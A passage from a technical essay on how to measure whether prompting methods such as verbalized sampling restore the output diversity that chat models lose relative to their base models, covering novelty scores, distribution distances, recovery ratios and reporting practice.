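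Judges rated expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, those with the rarest word sequences, as not creative about 91% of the time. One model wrote that someone "stitched the frayed edges of cloaks and ragged seams of fear", which is new but makes little sense. But a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for what it foreshadowed in the story, although its word sequences are common.

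The writers found only about 7% of all the selected expressions original, so the 91% is less bad than it sounds. Rarer expressions were still more likely to be called creative, with the odds nearly doubling for each standard deviation of n-gram novelty. But in text by the OLMo models, rarer expressions were also less likely to fit their context, which was not true of the human fiction. A prompt that pushes a model toward unusual wording can therefore raise its novelty score partly by producing more mistakes.

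### Comparing with the model's ordinary answers

For a recovery test, the most relevant existing text is what the chat model writes under direct prompting. Chen and colleagues use such a comparison in their study of system prompts. For each request they collect a pool of reference answers, R, and calculate

novelty = average over prompted answers y of [minimum over r in R of d(y, r)],

where d is the distance between two answers. Each answer's score is therefore its distance from the nearest answer in the pool.

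These references come from the same chat model under its default prompt, although the paper calls them "base responses" and describes them as coming from a base model. The experiment included no model without post-training, so a high score shows that a prompt moved the answers away from the chat model's defaults, but not whether they moved closer to the original base model's answers.

The language model that rated quality and diversity in their test of three small models also rated novelty against the pool, again from 1 to 5. The average scores were:

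| Method | Novelty |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1.00 |
| Min-p sampling with the default prompt | 1.22 |
| "Another one" over several turns | 2.94 |
| One of ten system prompts per answer, without optimization | 3.05 |
| Verbalized sampling | 3.67 |

Direct prompting scores 1.00 because the pool consists of its own answers, so each one matches itself. New direct answers would score a little higher. Min-p sampling gives a rough idea of how much higher, since it draws new answers from the same prompt and changes only how the software discards unlikely tokens.

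Verbalized sampling had the highest novelty but also the lowest quality. The most extreme case was Qwen3 1.7B writing passages of novels, poems and speeches. With verbalized sampling, its texts scored 4.50 for novelty and 1.13 for quality. Their diversity was 1.52, almost the same as under direct prompting (1.53). The texts were far from the model's usual answers, but they were similar to one another and close to worthless.

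Word sequences (n-grams) were even less informative in this test. Several methods scored close to the maximum when Chen and colleagues used them to measure novelty. A pool of ordinary answers is tiny compared with the web, so almost any rewording will be missing from the pool and count as novel.

A small pool also makes old ideas look new. If a chat model uses an idea in a share p of its direct answers, a pool of K answers misses that idea with probability

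(1 − p)^K.

Suppose the model calls time a thief in 10% of its answers. A pool of five answers has a 59% chance of lacking this metaphor, so the metaphor would usually count as new if a prompt produced it. That chance falls to 12% with 20 answers and about 0.5% with 50.

Scores that average the distance to the whole pool can also be high even if the prompt does nothing. If prompted and ordinary answers come from the same distribution, the average distance between the two groups equals the average distance within each. In the design test by Carichon and colleagues, average novelty and average diversity were within 0.003 of each other for three models (0.428 and 0.431 for GPT-4o, for example). Those averages are no clear evidence that the creativity prompts moved the ideas away from the ordinary ones, although individual prompts may have done so. Qwen3 was the exception, with ideas that were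 unusual but similar to each other.

Some novelty scores don't compare the content of answers. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart in meaning the words within a text are, then takes the absolute difference between that figure and the same figure for a reference set. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor could therefore get the same score if their words were equally varied. Because the difference is absolute, a text whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel. The paper uses the score as one of several training signals, but it would be a poor way to tell whether a prompt had produced a new idea.

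### Scoring with the model's own probabilities

A tester who has access to a model's probabilities can measure how unusual an answer is without collecting a pool. The CoVO score, from Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, does this for an answer x to a request z:

CoVO = λ₁ log p(z | x) − λ₂ log p(x | z).

The first term measures value by how easily a reference model could infer the request from the answer. To calculate it, Franceschelli and Musolesi add a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the answer and measure the probability of the original request as a reply. The second term measures originality, which is higher when the answer is less probable given the request. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms, and both terms are averages per token so that length does not dominate.

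The value term should penalise a blog footer, since nobody could guess from it that the request was for a metaphor about time. But the originality term applies to exact strings. In the earlier example, a model gives river metaphors 95% of the time, in 100 equally likely wordings. If the other 5% are thief metaphors in only two equally likely wordings, each river sentence has a probability of 0.95% and each thief sentence 2.5%. Every river metaphor then counts as more original than either thief metaphor, provided the sentences are equally long.

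CoVO's published experiments use the score as a reward for further training, so they don't show whether a prompt can restore diversity. A tester could still use the formula with the chat model as the reference, as long as someone also checks the ideas.

### What novelty adds to a recovery claim

Novelty relative to the web or the training data is weak evidence of recovery. The thief metaphor is old, and a base model that learned from ordinary writing will produce many familiar ideas like it. A prompt could restore all of them without changing the novelty score, or could lower it. The score would rise if a prompt made the model write strange sentences.

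Novelty relative to direct prompting is more useful, because it shows whether a prompt produces answers the model does not normally give. In the running example, the six direct answers form the pool, and all of them use flowing water. Five of the six prompted answers share no four-word sequence with the pool, but only two, the thief and the sculptor, have a new idea. With the distances assumed earlier, the prompted answers are on average 0.175 from the nearest direct answer. Six paraphrases of the river would score 0.15, so the two new ideas barely raise the average.

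Counting ideas is a better way to measure novelty. The tester collects a large pool of direct answers and a separate set of direct answers, then labels the ideas in both and in the usable prompted answers. The tester reports the share of prompted answers whose idea is missing from the pool, next to the same share for the separate direct set. If the shares are 40% and 3%, for example, the prompted answers clearly go beyond the model's usual ones. If they are 40% and 35%, the pool is too small to show much.

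The model may still sometimes give an answer by default even if that answer is missing from the pool. It takes about 300 direct answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an idea that the model uses 1% of the time. A prompt that raises such an idea to 10% makes a real difference to users, even if the idea would turn up in a larger pool.

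## Checking that the prompted model gives the same answers as the base model

Two models can each give ten ideas in a hundred answers without sharing any of those ideas. If their ideas are equally spread out, the models will score about the same on every measure of diversity, because such measures don't record which ideas the answers contain. So to show that a prompt restored the base model's own variety, a tester has to compare the prompted model's answers with the base model's.

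Prompts sometimes raise the number of different answers by replacing one set of answers with another. When Parikh asked 44 chat models to name a fruit, they gave only four different ones. The prompt "Name an unusual fruit" raised the number to twelve, but two new fruits, durian and rambutan, made up 78% of the answers.

### Comparing ideas and their frequencies

Suppose a tester labels 100 usable metaphors about time from a base model, and 100 from its chat model under each of two prompts, A and B. These counts are invented:

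| Idea | Base model | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Thief | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rubber band | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Worm | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Candle | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Sculptor | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Healer | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The base model and prompt A both have five ideas and an effective number of 4.35, so prompt A's recovery ratio is 100%. But three of prompt A's five ideas never appear in the base model's answers.

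The simplest tests compare the sets of ideas the two models give. Overlap is the number of shared ideas divided by the number that appear in either set. Coverage is the share of the base model's ideas that the prompted model also gives. Weighting coverage by how often the base model uses each idea can make missing a common idea count for more than missing a rare one.

Other tests compare frequencies. If p is an idea's share of the base model's answers and q its share of the prompted model's, then

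total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|.

This is the fraction of one model's answers that would have to change to give the other model's frequencies. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

It penalises the prompted model heavily for nearly omitting an idea that the base model uses, and it is infinite if the prompted model never gives that idea. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each model with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

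JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for models that share nothing.

| Test against the base model | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery ratio, effective number | 100% | 115% |
| Overlap of ideas | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Coverage of ideas | 40% | 100% |
| Coverage, weighted by frequency | 60% | 100% |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.20 |
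| KL divergence, natural logarithms | Infinite | 0.14 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Prompt B brings back every idea but makes them all equally common. Prompts for lists tend to do this, because a list normally includes each idea once, however common it is in the base model's answers. That is fine for someone who wants options, but it does not restore the base model's distribution.

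In practice, these distances are never zero, even between two samples from the same model. Two sets of 100 answers from the base model in the table would have a total variation distance of about 0.11 on average, and two sets of 30 about 0.19. With only 30 answers per model, prompt B would therefore be hard to tell apart from the base model. Splitting the base model's answers into random halves and comparing them shows how large this noise is. Parikh used this kind of check to test whether chat models' one-word answers had drifted over three months. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the earlier and later answers was 0.031, almost the same as the 0.028 between random halves.

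A base model's answers also change with the frame, so the tester should measure the distance between the same base model's answers under two frames. The tester can't reasonably expect a prompted chat model's answers to be closer to the base model's than the answers under those two frames are to each other.

### Ideas the sample missed

Coverage counts only the base-model ideas that the tester happened to see. The ideas that appear just once give a rough estimate of what is missing. If f₁ ideas appear once in n answers and f₂ appear twice, then

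chance that the next answer has a new idea ≈ f₁/n,

number of unseen ideas ≈ f₁²/(2f₂), or somewhat more.

Suppose 100 base-model answers contain 18 different ideas, of which eight appear once and four appear twice. About 8% of further answers would contain a new idea, and the model probably has at least eight ideas that the sample missed. A prompted model that gives 12 of the 18 has covered 67% of the known ideas, but its coverage of the rest is unknown.

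For the same reason, an idea that appears only under the prompt may not be new to the base model. If the weights are public, the tester can check by giving the base model an opening such as "Time is a" and reading the probability of "sculptor" as the next word. This works best for short answers, since a longer idea can be worded in many ways.

Both estimates assume that each answer comes from a separate call. If the model lists its answers in one call and avoids repeats, too many ideas will appear only once. The estimates also depend on how the answers are labeled, since splitting one idea across several labels creates extra ideas that appear only once.

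### Web counts as a stand-in for the base model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether verbalized sampling recovers the distribution of answers as well as their variety. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to name all the US states with a probability for each, and averaged the probabilities over ten trials. For comparison, they counted how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents.

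The KL divergence from the web counts was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a plain list that gives every state the same weight. With direct prompting, the divergences were about 16 for Claude and 15 for GPT-4.1, because the models left out states. In 500 answers, for example, Claude said California 95% of the time and named only two other states. The true divergence is infinite when a model leaves out states, so those two figures mostly reflect the tiny number used in place of zero in the calculation.

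The result is good evidence that the chat models still have information about how prominent each state is. It is weaker evidence that prompting restores the base model's distribution, for two reasons.

First, the probabilities a model states may differ from the ones it samples with. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues measured how often models actually gave each answer to 40 questions with many correct answers. The average KL divergence from web counts under verbalized sampling was 3.6 for Claude and 3.7 for GPT-4.1. The two tests used different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the tests is very large.

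That second test also measured coverage of the correct answers. Averaged over eight models, 100 responses covered 10% of the correct answers under direct prompting, 64% with a plain list and 67% with verbalized sampling, so the stated probabilities added little. Each list had 20 answers, so five lists made up the 100. If no list repeats an answer, no answer can make up more than 5% of the total, so the method can't match the frequency of an answer that is more common than that.

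Second, web counts only approximate the base model's own distribution, and Zhang and colleagues call theirs a proxy. Washington ranks third in their counts, after New York and California, presumably because a search for the name also finds the capital and the president. Those uses should have little effect on a base model's answer to "Name a US state". Claude and GPT-4.1 were also trained on other data, and their base models are not public.

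Word frequency predicts chat models' choices poorly, too. Only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories had a favourite answer that was also the most frequently used word among the answers given. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the models gave it in only 4 of 828 answers to "Name a vegetable". Base models already ranked many of the same favourites first, so their preferences probably don't follow word frequency closely either. A proper test would sample the base version of an open model on the same questions.

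### Random choices with a known target

Some tasks have a correct distribution, so the tester can measure how far each model is from it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They collected 1,500 answers from each model to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7 and were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so a prompt that perfectly restored the base model's distribution would still leave a mild bias towards 7.

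They then asked for ten numbers at once. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four post-trained versions spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did. However, their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which ten fair draws would produce only about 0.15% of the time. Truly random sequences most often had three repeats, as did the base model's. An even overall spread therefore doesn't show that a model repeats numbers as often as random draws would, and the dice test of verbalized sampling has the same weakness.

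Two games penalized predictable play. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to its most likely move. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, fine-tuned only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
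| Tülu, final | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

West and Potts also held poetry contests on four topics, each with five poems from the base model and five from each of two chat models. The base model wrote the poem judged most original in all four contests, most pleasant in none and most preferred in one. Choosing one winner per contest shows a model's best work, but it reveals little about how varied the model's poems are and doesn't test whether a prompted chat model would write poems like the base model's.

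A prompt can bring chat models' answers much closer to a known target distribution. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instruct the model to write a random string first and then use it to choose an answer. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, the model might write "k7Qz", add up the numerical codes of the characters to get 365, and keep the last digit. Digits 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, so 5 gives tails.

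The method works because biases in single characters tend to cancel out in the sum. With M options, where M is a prime number, and independently chosen characters, the remaining bias in total variation is at most

½ √(M − 1) × Π (2dᵢ),

where dᵢ is how far character i alone would be from an even choice. With three options, ten characters and a d of 0.25 for each, the limit is 0.0007. If the characters are very predictable, with a d of 0.5 or more, the formula gives no such guarantee.

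On the 30% coin, GPT-4o's Jensen–Shannon divergence (with natural logarithms) was 0.117 under an ordinary prompt, the same as for a model that always outputs tails. With the string, it fell to 0.010. DeepSeek-R1's divergence fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as good as a real random number generator, which scored 0.0019 with the same number of samples.

The method also helped on NoveltyBench's open-ended requests, which don't supply the options. With eight separate calls per request, DeepSeek-R1's number of different answers rose from 4.70 to 6.19 on prompts written by the benchmark's team, and from 3.39 to 5.25 on requests from real users. Each call gave one answer, so the gain doesn't come from avoiding repeats within a list. But Misaki and Akiba found that in its reasoning, the model usually listed some options and used the string to pick one. The string makes the choice more random, but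 the options still come from the chat model. The experiment included no base model, so it doesn't show whether a base model would give the same options. The method is also unreliable in models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, which may get the arithmetic wrong.

### Why sampling settings cannot close the gap

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to two faults in a model's next-token probabilities. In poor order calibration, the model ranks invalid tokens above valid ones. In poor shape calibration, it ranks the valid tokens correctly but gives nearly all the probability to a few of them.

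One experiment tested whether the model ranked tokens in the wrong order or only gave its probability distribution the wrong shape. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name a random state. At each step, a filter was given the number of tokens that could lead to a real state, but not which ones they were, and kept that many from the top of the ranking. With this filter, the model could reach perfect validity and perfect diversity at once, so it had ranked the valid tokens first and the remaining fault was in the shape. Ordinary filters such as top-p did worse because they have to estimate where the valid tokens end. On random digits, the experimental filter did not immediately produce high diversity, which suggests that the order was also wrong there.

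Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove a limit on how much diversity raising the temperature can produce. If token probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and nearly every answer must be valid, then diversity is at most about (1/2)^m of what is possible, where m is the number of steps with more than one valid token. With ten such steps, the limit is about 0.1%.

This limit applies when the temperature changes but the prompt stays the same. A new prompt produces new probabilities, so the proof doesn't rule out recovery by prompting. The proof also doesn't show that post-training causes the problem, and the paper leaves open which stage of training does.

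The diversity score reaches its maximum of 1 when a model gives every valid answer equally often. If the target is instead the distribution of state names in the web counts, the ideal score is lower. That distribution had a KL divergence of 0.44 from an even spread, so a model that matched it exactly would score e^(−0.44), or about 0.65. Raising that model's score to 1 would move it away from the web's distribution.

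### When the base model is the wrong target

A base model reproduces the skews of its training text. For example, it tends to mention New York more than Wyoming because people write about New York more. Someone who needs test addresses from every state should aim for an even spread, and someone simulating where Americans live should use population figures. Neither use depends on whether a prompt restored the base model's variety.

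When the goal is to simulate people, the natural target is the answers of a sample of people. Parikh compared chat models with an older survey in which US undergraduates listed members of 20 categories, using only each student's first answer. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were oak, compared with 31% of the students'. For fruit, 14% of students said orange, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

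More variety would sometimes make the models match people less closely, though. When asked for a country, for example, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. The survey is only a rough guide to how people would answer a single request, because the students were a narrow group from around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could.

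Matching a population's frequencies may not be enough. Suppose half of a group always associates fame with gold and the other half always with red. A simulated group in which everyone picks gold or red at random each time has the same overall frequencies but no lasting differences between people.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used a test that aims to detect such differences. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen a colour for each of 199 words, twice per word. Murthy and her co-authors asked chat models for two colour codes per word, with 150 simulated people per model. For each word the score is

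average over people of |own distance − group distance| / √2,

where "own distance" is how far apart one person's two colours are, and "group distance" is the average between different people's colours. Real people scored 15.82, and no model reached that level, whether the researchers raised the temperature or changed the prompt.

The formula is flawed because it drops the sign of each person's difference before averaging. If gold and red are 60 units apart, the group with fixed opinions and the group that picks at random both score 21. Averaging each person's own distance before subtracting would give 21 for the first group and 0 for the second. The flaw inflates the scores of models that answer erratically, so it can't explain why the models scored below people.

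Changing the prompt increased diversity more than raising the temperature did. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) report that placing unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased diversity more than personas did. This suggests that much of the gain was noise rather than differences between simulated people.

Models trained on preferences generally scored lower than their counterparts without that training. But most of those counterparts had already learned to follow instructions, and the one true base model gave too many invalid answers to be included in the colour test. The human baseline therefore shows that these chat models vary less than people, but not whether their base models were closer to human variation.

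## Working out how much diversity was recovered

Once the base model, direct prompting and the prompt under test have comparable scores, the tester can work out how much diversity the prompt recovered. Write B for the base model's score, D for the chat model's score under direct prompting and P for its score under the prompt. Two calculations are possible:

recovery ratio = P / B

share of loss regained = (P − D) / (B − D).

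Published claims usually report the recovery ratio. This ratio counts variety that the chat model shows even without the prompt as if the prompt had restored it. The share of loss regained leaves that variety out.

### The Tulu experiment

The best-known recovery figure comes from a test by Zhang and colleagues on Tulu 3, a family of models trained from the Llama 3.1 70B base model, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Each model wrote 30 continuations for each of 100 poem openings. The diversity score was the average embedding distance multiplied by 100, and the base model scored 45.4.

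| Chat model | Direct prompting | Verbalized sampling | Recovery ratio | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | About 30 | About 66% | About 37% |
| After preference optimization | 10.8 | 30.3 | 67% | 56% |

The 67% that Zhang and colleagues report (66.8% before rounding) is the diversity under verbalized sampling as a share of the base model's diversity. It includes the 24% that direct prompting already kept. Post-training had removed 34.6 points, and verbalized sampling brought back 19.5 of them, or 56%.

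The share recovered can rise even when a prompt's output is no more diverse. Verbalized sampling scored about the same after both stages, but the share rose from 37% to 56% because direct prompting had become more repetitive. This is a good reason to report both figures.

The theory behind verbalized sampling covers preference training, which removed only 10 points. The prompt added almost twice as many, more than undoing that loss. The 15 points still missing with the prompt were already missing after fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the drop at that stage.

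A third way to describe the same result is that verbalized sampling beat direct prompting by 183%. In the abstract of their ICML paper, Zhang and colleagues similarly report gains of 1.6 to 2.1 times over direct prompting in creative writing. These figures don't measure recovery because they leave out the base model. A prompt doubles a score whether it raises it from 2 to 4 or from 20 to 40, regardless of what the base model scored.

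Meta's own chat model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, has the same base model as Tulu and was also tested on the poem task. If the base score of 45.4 applies to that test too, recovery can also be calculated for this model. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety.

| Prompt | Diversity | Recovery ratio | Share of loss regained | Quality | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
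| Direct | 12.4 | 27% | None | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| Plain list | 24.2 | 53% | 36% | 41.5 | 23.5 |
| Verbalized sampling | 28.0 | 62% | 47% | 41.5 | 21.9 |
| Verbalized sampling, reasoning first | 32.2 | 71% | 60% | 41.8 | 20.4 |

A plain list supplied 11.8 of the 15.6 points that verbalized sampling added, and it caused the whole drop in quality. The overlap in wording hardly changed, so a tester using ROUGE-L would have found no recovery from standard verbalized sampling. One possible reason is that every poem starts with the same given line, which makes up more of a short poem than of a long one.

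Liu and colleagues also found that stating probabilities had mixed effects on simple questions. With up to 100 answers, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. A recovery figure for verbalized sampling should therefore appear next to one for a plain list.

### What could move the 67%

The appendices to the verbalized sampling paper include the chat models' instructions, which ask for poems of roughly a specified word count. The appendices give no prompt for the base model and describe no filter for the quality or length of its poems. No one counted ideas in this test, either. The table shows how closing each gap would probably change the ratio.

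| Gap in the comparison | Effect of closing it on the ratio |
|---|---|
| The base model's score may include failed poems | Up |
| Verbalized sampling wrote five poems per call, which makes repeats easy to avoid | Down |
| The base model ran at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0 | Down |
| The score reflects wording as well as ideas | Down |
| The base model's frame is unknown | Either way |
| The length of the base model's poems is unknown | Either way |

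Failed poems could have the largest effect. Suppose that 10% of the base model's texts were unrelated to the poem and that any pair containing one scored 89, as in the running example. The usable poems would then have an average distance of 35.2, because

0.81 × 35.2 + 0.19 × 89 = 45.4.

If all the chat model's poems were usable, the recovery ratio would be 86% and the share regained would be 80%. With a 5% failure rate, they would be about 75% and 65%. Nobody has published the actual failure rate, and a large base model continuing a poem may rarely fail.

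Writing five poems per call probably matters less. Of the 435 pairs of poems for each opening, only 60 come from the same call. If those pairs had an average distance of 40, the pairs from different calls would average 28.7, and the ratio would be 63%. Zhang and colleagues tried up to 20 poems per call with two other models and found that larger numbers generally raised diversity but somewhat lowered quality, so 67% isn't the method's upper limit.

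To correct the ratio for rewording, the tester would subtract s, the typical distance between two poems with the same idea, from both P and B. Nobody measured s for these poems. If direct prompting always gave the same idea in different words, s would equal direct prompting's diversity score of 10.8, and the corrected ratio would be 56%, the same as the share of lost diversity regained.

The base model's frame could raise or lower the result, since plain continuation usually gives more variety than an assistant-style opening. Whether the score included the poems' opening line matters less. The chat models' poems repeat that line, so if the base model's scored text left it out, the base model's poems would look more different from one another than they should.

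Random variation probably affects the ratio much less than the missing information about the base model, which could easily move it by 20 percentage points. For the Llama model, the paper reports a spread of 2.4 for the direct prompting score and 4.3 for the verbalized sampling score. If these are standard deviations over the 100 openings, the standard errors are below half a point. A similar spread in the Tulu test would leave the ratio uncertain by only a few percentage points.

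### One set of answers, many results

The eighteen metaphors in the running example give recovery ratios from 37% to 172%. The table puts them side by side.

| What the tester scores | Base | Direct | Prompted | Recovery ratio | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1, all answers | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 172% | 228% |
| Embedding distance, all answers | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 37% | 32% |
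| Embedding distance, usable answers | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 80% | 76% |
| Ideas, with failures counted as ideas | 6 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 40% |
| Usable ideas from six attempts | 4 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 67% |
| Ideas in four usable answers | 4 | 1 | 2.33 | 58% | 44% |
| The base model's own ideas, from six attempts | 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% |

Distinct-1 gives the highest ratio because it counts the prompted model's rewording as diversity. The base model's two failures explain the gap between the embedding results and also lower the ratio for six ideas to 50%. The 75% figure suits a claim about the yield from a fixed number of calls, and the 58% figure one about the variety among good answers. The last row is closest to the claim that prompting restores the base model's own variety, because it excludes the sculptor, which the base model did not use in this sample.

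Neither formula can correct a measure that counts paraphrases as diversity. With embedding distance as the measure, six rewordings of the river metaphor would still count as recovering 40% of the lost diversity.

The share does have the mathematical advantage that it stays the same if you add a constant to all three scores or multiply them all by the same nonzero number. It therefore works for scores that have no natural zero, and for scores such as self-BLEU where lower means more diverse. Adding a constant to the scores would change the recovery ratio, however.

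Logarithmic scales also distort the recovery ratio. Springer and colleagues measured label entropy for stories, and their 2.5-billion-parameter base model scored 8.56 while the ordinary fine-tuned version scored 6.88. The ratio is 80%, but if the entropies are in bits, the drop of 1.68 means that the effective number of labels fell to 31% of the base model's.

They also tested a new training method that teaches the model to write short tags, such as a topic or a place, before each passage, and keeps post-training from narrowing the choice of tags. The resulting model scored 8.30, which on the entropy scale is a recovery ratio of 97% and a share regained of 85%. Converted to effective numbers, again assuming entropy is measured in bits, the figures are 84% and 76%.

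The choice of base model matters even here. The tagged model's own base model, trained on tagged documents, scored 8.27, and the tagged model had lost no diversity relative to it.

### Can anything be done at inference time?

Karouzos and colleagues base their conclusion that inference-time methods alone cannot address diversity collapse on a test of the three Olmo 3 Think models. They started each response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. They then compared the embedding diversity of the final answers with and without the reasoning.

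On most tasks diversity did not change. There were two small exceptions:

- On instructions with checkable constraints, diversity rose by 0.025. The gap between the base and Think models was 0.153, so the share regained was about 16%.
- On fiction prompts it rose by 0.046, or about 14% of the gap. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may impose a template on stories.

Removing the reasoning also reduced accuracy, by 18% on one set of school mathematics problems and by 32% on a set of geometry problems. On two of the mathematics sets, the answers became less consistent with one another, although their embeddings stayed just as close together. The researchers interpreted this as a wider range of wrong answers.

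The experiment supports the paper's narrower statement, that switching these models to direct answers does not bring diversity back, but it cannot support the broader one. Leaving the reasoning section empty doesn't instruct a model to vary its answers, and the experiment included no list prompts, personas or verbalized sampling. The models were also in an unfamiliar situation, as the paper acknowledges.

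In the Tulu result, prompting reduced the collapse, at least for poems scored by embeddings, but did not eliminate it. This contradicts the broad claim if the claim is that no prompt can reduce the collapse, but is consistent with it if the claim is only that prompting cannot restore everything. Running a plain list prompt and verbalized sampling on the same Olmo 3 checkpoints would be a much better test, because the base model and every stage of post-training are available.

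The story test by Springer and colleagues, on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, comes closer. They asked the chat model either to write 2, 8 or 32 diverse stories at once, or to write down ideas first and then a story based on them. Requesting several stories increased diversity more, but neither method made the chat models' stories as diverse as the base models'.

The scoring strengthens that result in one respect. It pooled all the stories from all the calls, so the chat models got full credit for avoiding repeats within a list and still fell short. However, off-topic text from the base models could have produced unusual labels and widened the gap. The paper concludes that the collapse would not disappear "with the right prompting recipe". That goes too far, because it tested only two recipes on one story opening and did not test lists with probabilities.

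Changing the weights can add to the diversity a prompt recovers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* presents verbalized sampling and restoring pretrained layers as complementary because the prompt exposes more candidates and the restored layers make additional correct answers more likely.

Another option is to combine two models. In base-aligned collaboration, developed by Wang and colleagues, a router chooses whether the base model or the chat model writes each token. Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), has a chapter on the method and reports a better trade-off between diversity and quality than either model achieves alone. The method needs no retraining, so it contradicts the claim that nothing can be done at inference time. But because the base model writes some of the text, the result doesn't show that the chat model had kept the variety, and the method can't help users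 who have access only to the chat model.

### What to report

A published recovery figure should let readers see how much the prompt added and how much depends on the tester's choices. A sufficient report contains the following:

1. **All the scores and both ratios.** Give the base model, direct prompting, a plain list and the prompt under test. State the number of answers per call and the sampling settings.
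2. **One measure for each level.** Use one lexical score, one embedding score and a count of ideas. Convert entropies to effective numbers before dividing. For the ideas, also say how many of the base model's own came back.
3. **Usable answers only.** Apply the same filter to every condition, and report what share of answers passed it.
4. **Equal sample sizes.** Compare the same number of usable answers for each prompt, and take one answer per call when counting ideas.
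5. **Intervals over prompts.** Show how much the ratios would vary with a different set of prompts.
6. **Several base frames.** Give the result for each frame, including plain continuation, instead of choosing one.

To calculate a 95% interval for each ratio, the tester can draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, then average each condition's scores over that draw and calculate both ratios from the averages. The tester does this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of each ratio's values as its interval. Each time, every condition should use the same draw, since a topic that allows varied answers tends to raise all the scores together.

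Averaging scores across prompts before dividing is important for the share of loss regained, because that share becomes unstable when the base model is barely more diverse than direct prompting. Suppose one prompt has scores of 40 for the base model, 10 for direct prompting and 30 for the prompted model, and another has 12, 10 and 20. Their shares are 67% and 500%, which average 283%. Averaging the scores first gives 26, 10 and 25, and a more sensible share of 94%.

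The base frame can matter more than anything else on the list. In this invented example, direct prompting scores 2 and the prompted chat model scores 5, where the score is the effective number of ideas among 20 usable answers.

| Base model's frame | Base score | Recovery ratio | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continuation | 12 | 42% | 30% |
| Assistant-style opening | 6 | 83% | 75% |

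The prompted model is nearly as diverse as the base model when both write as assistants, but it regains less than a third of the diversity lost relative to the base model's plain continuations. A tester who used only the assistant-style opening could report that the prompt had recovered most of the base model's diversity, so the report includes both comparisons.
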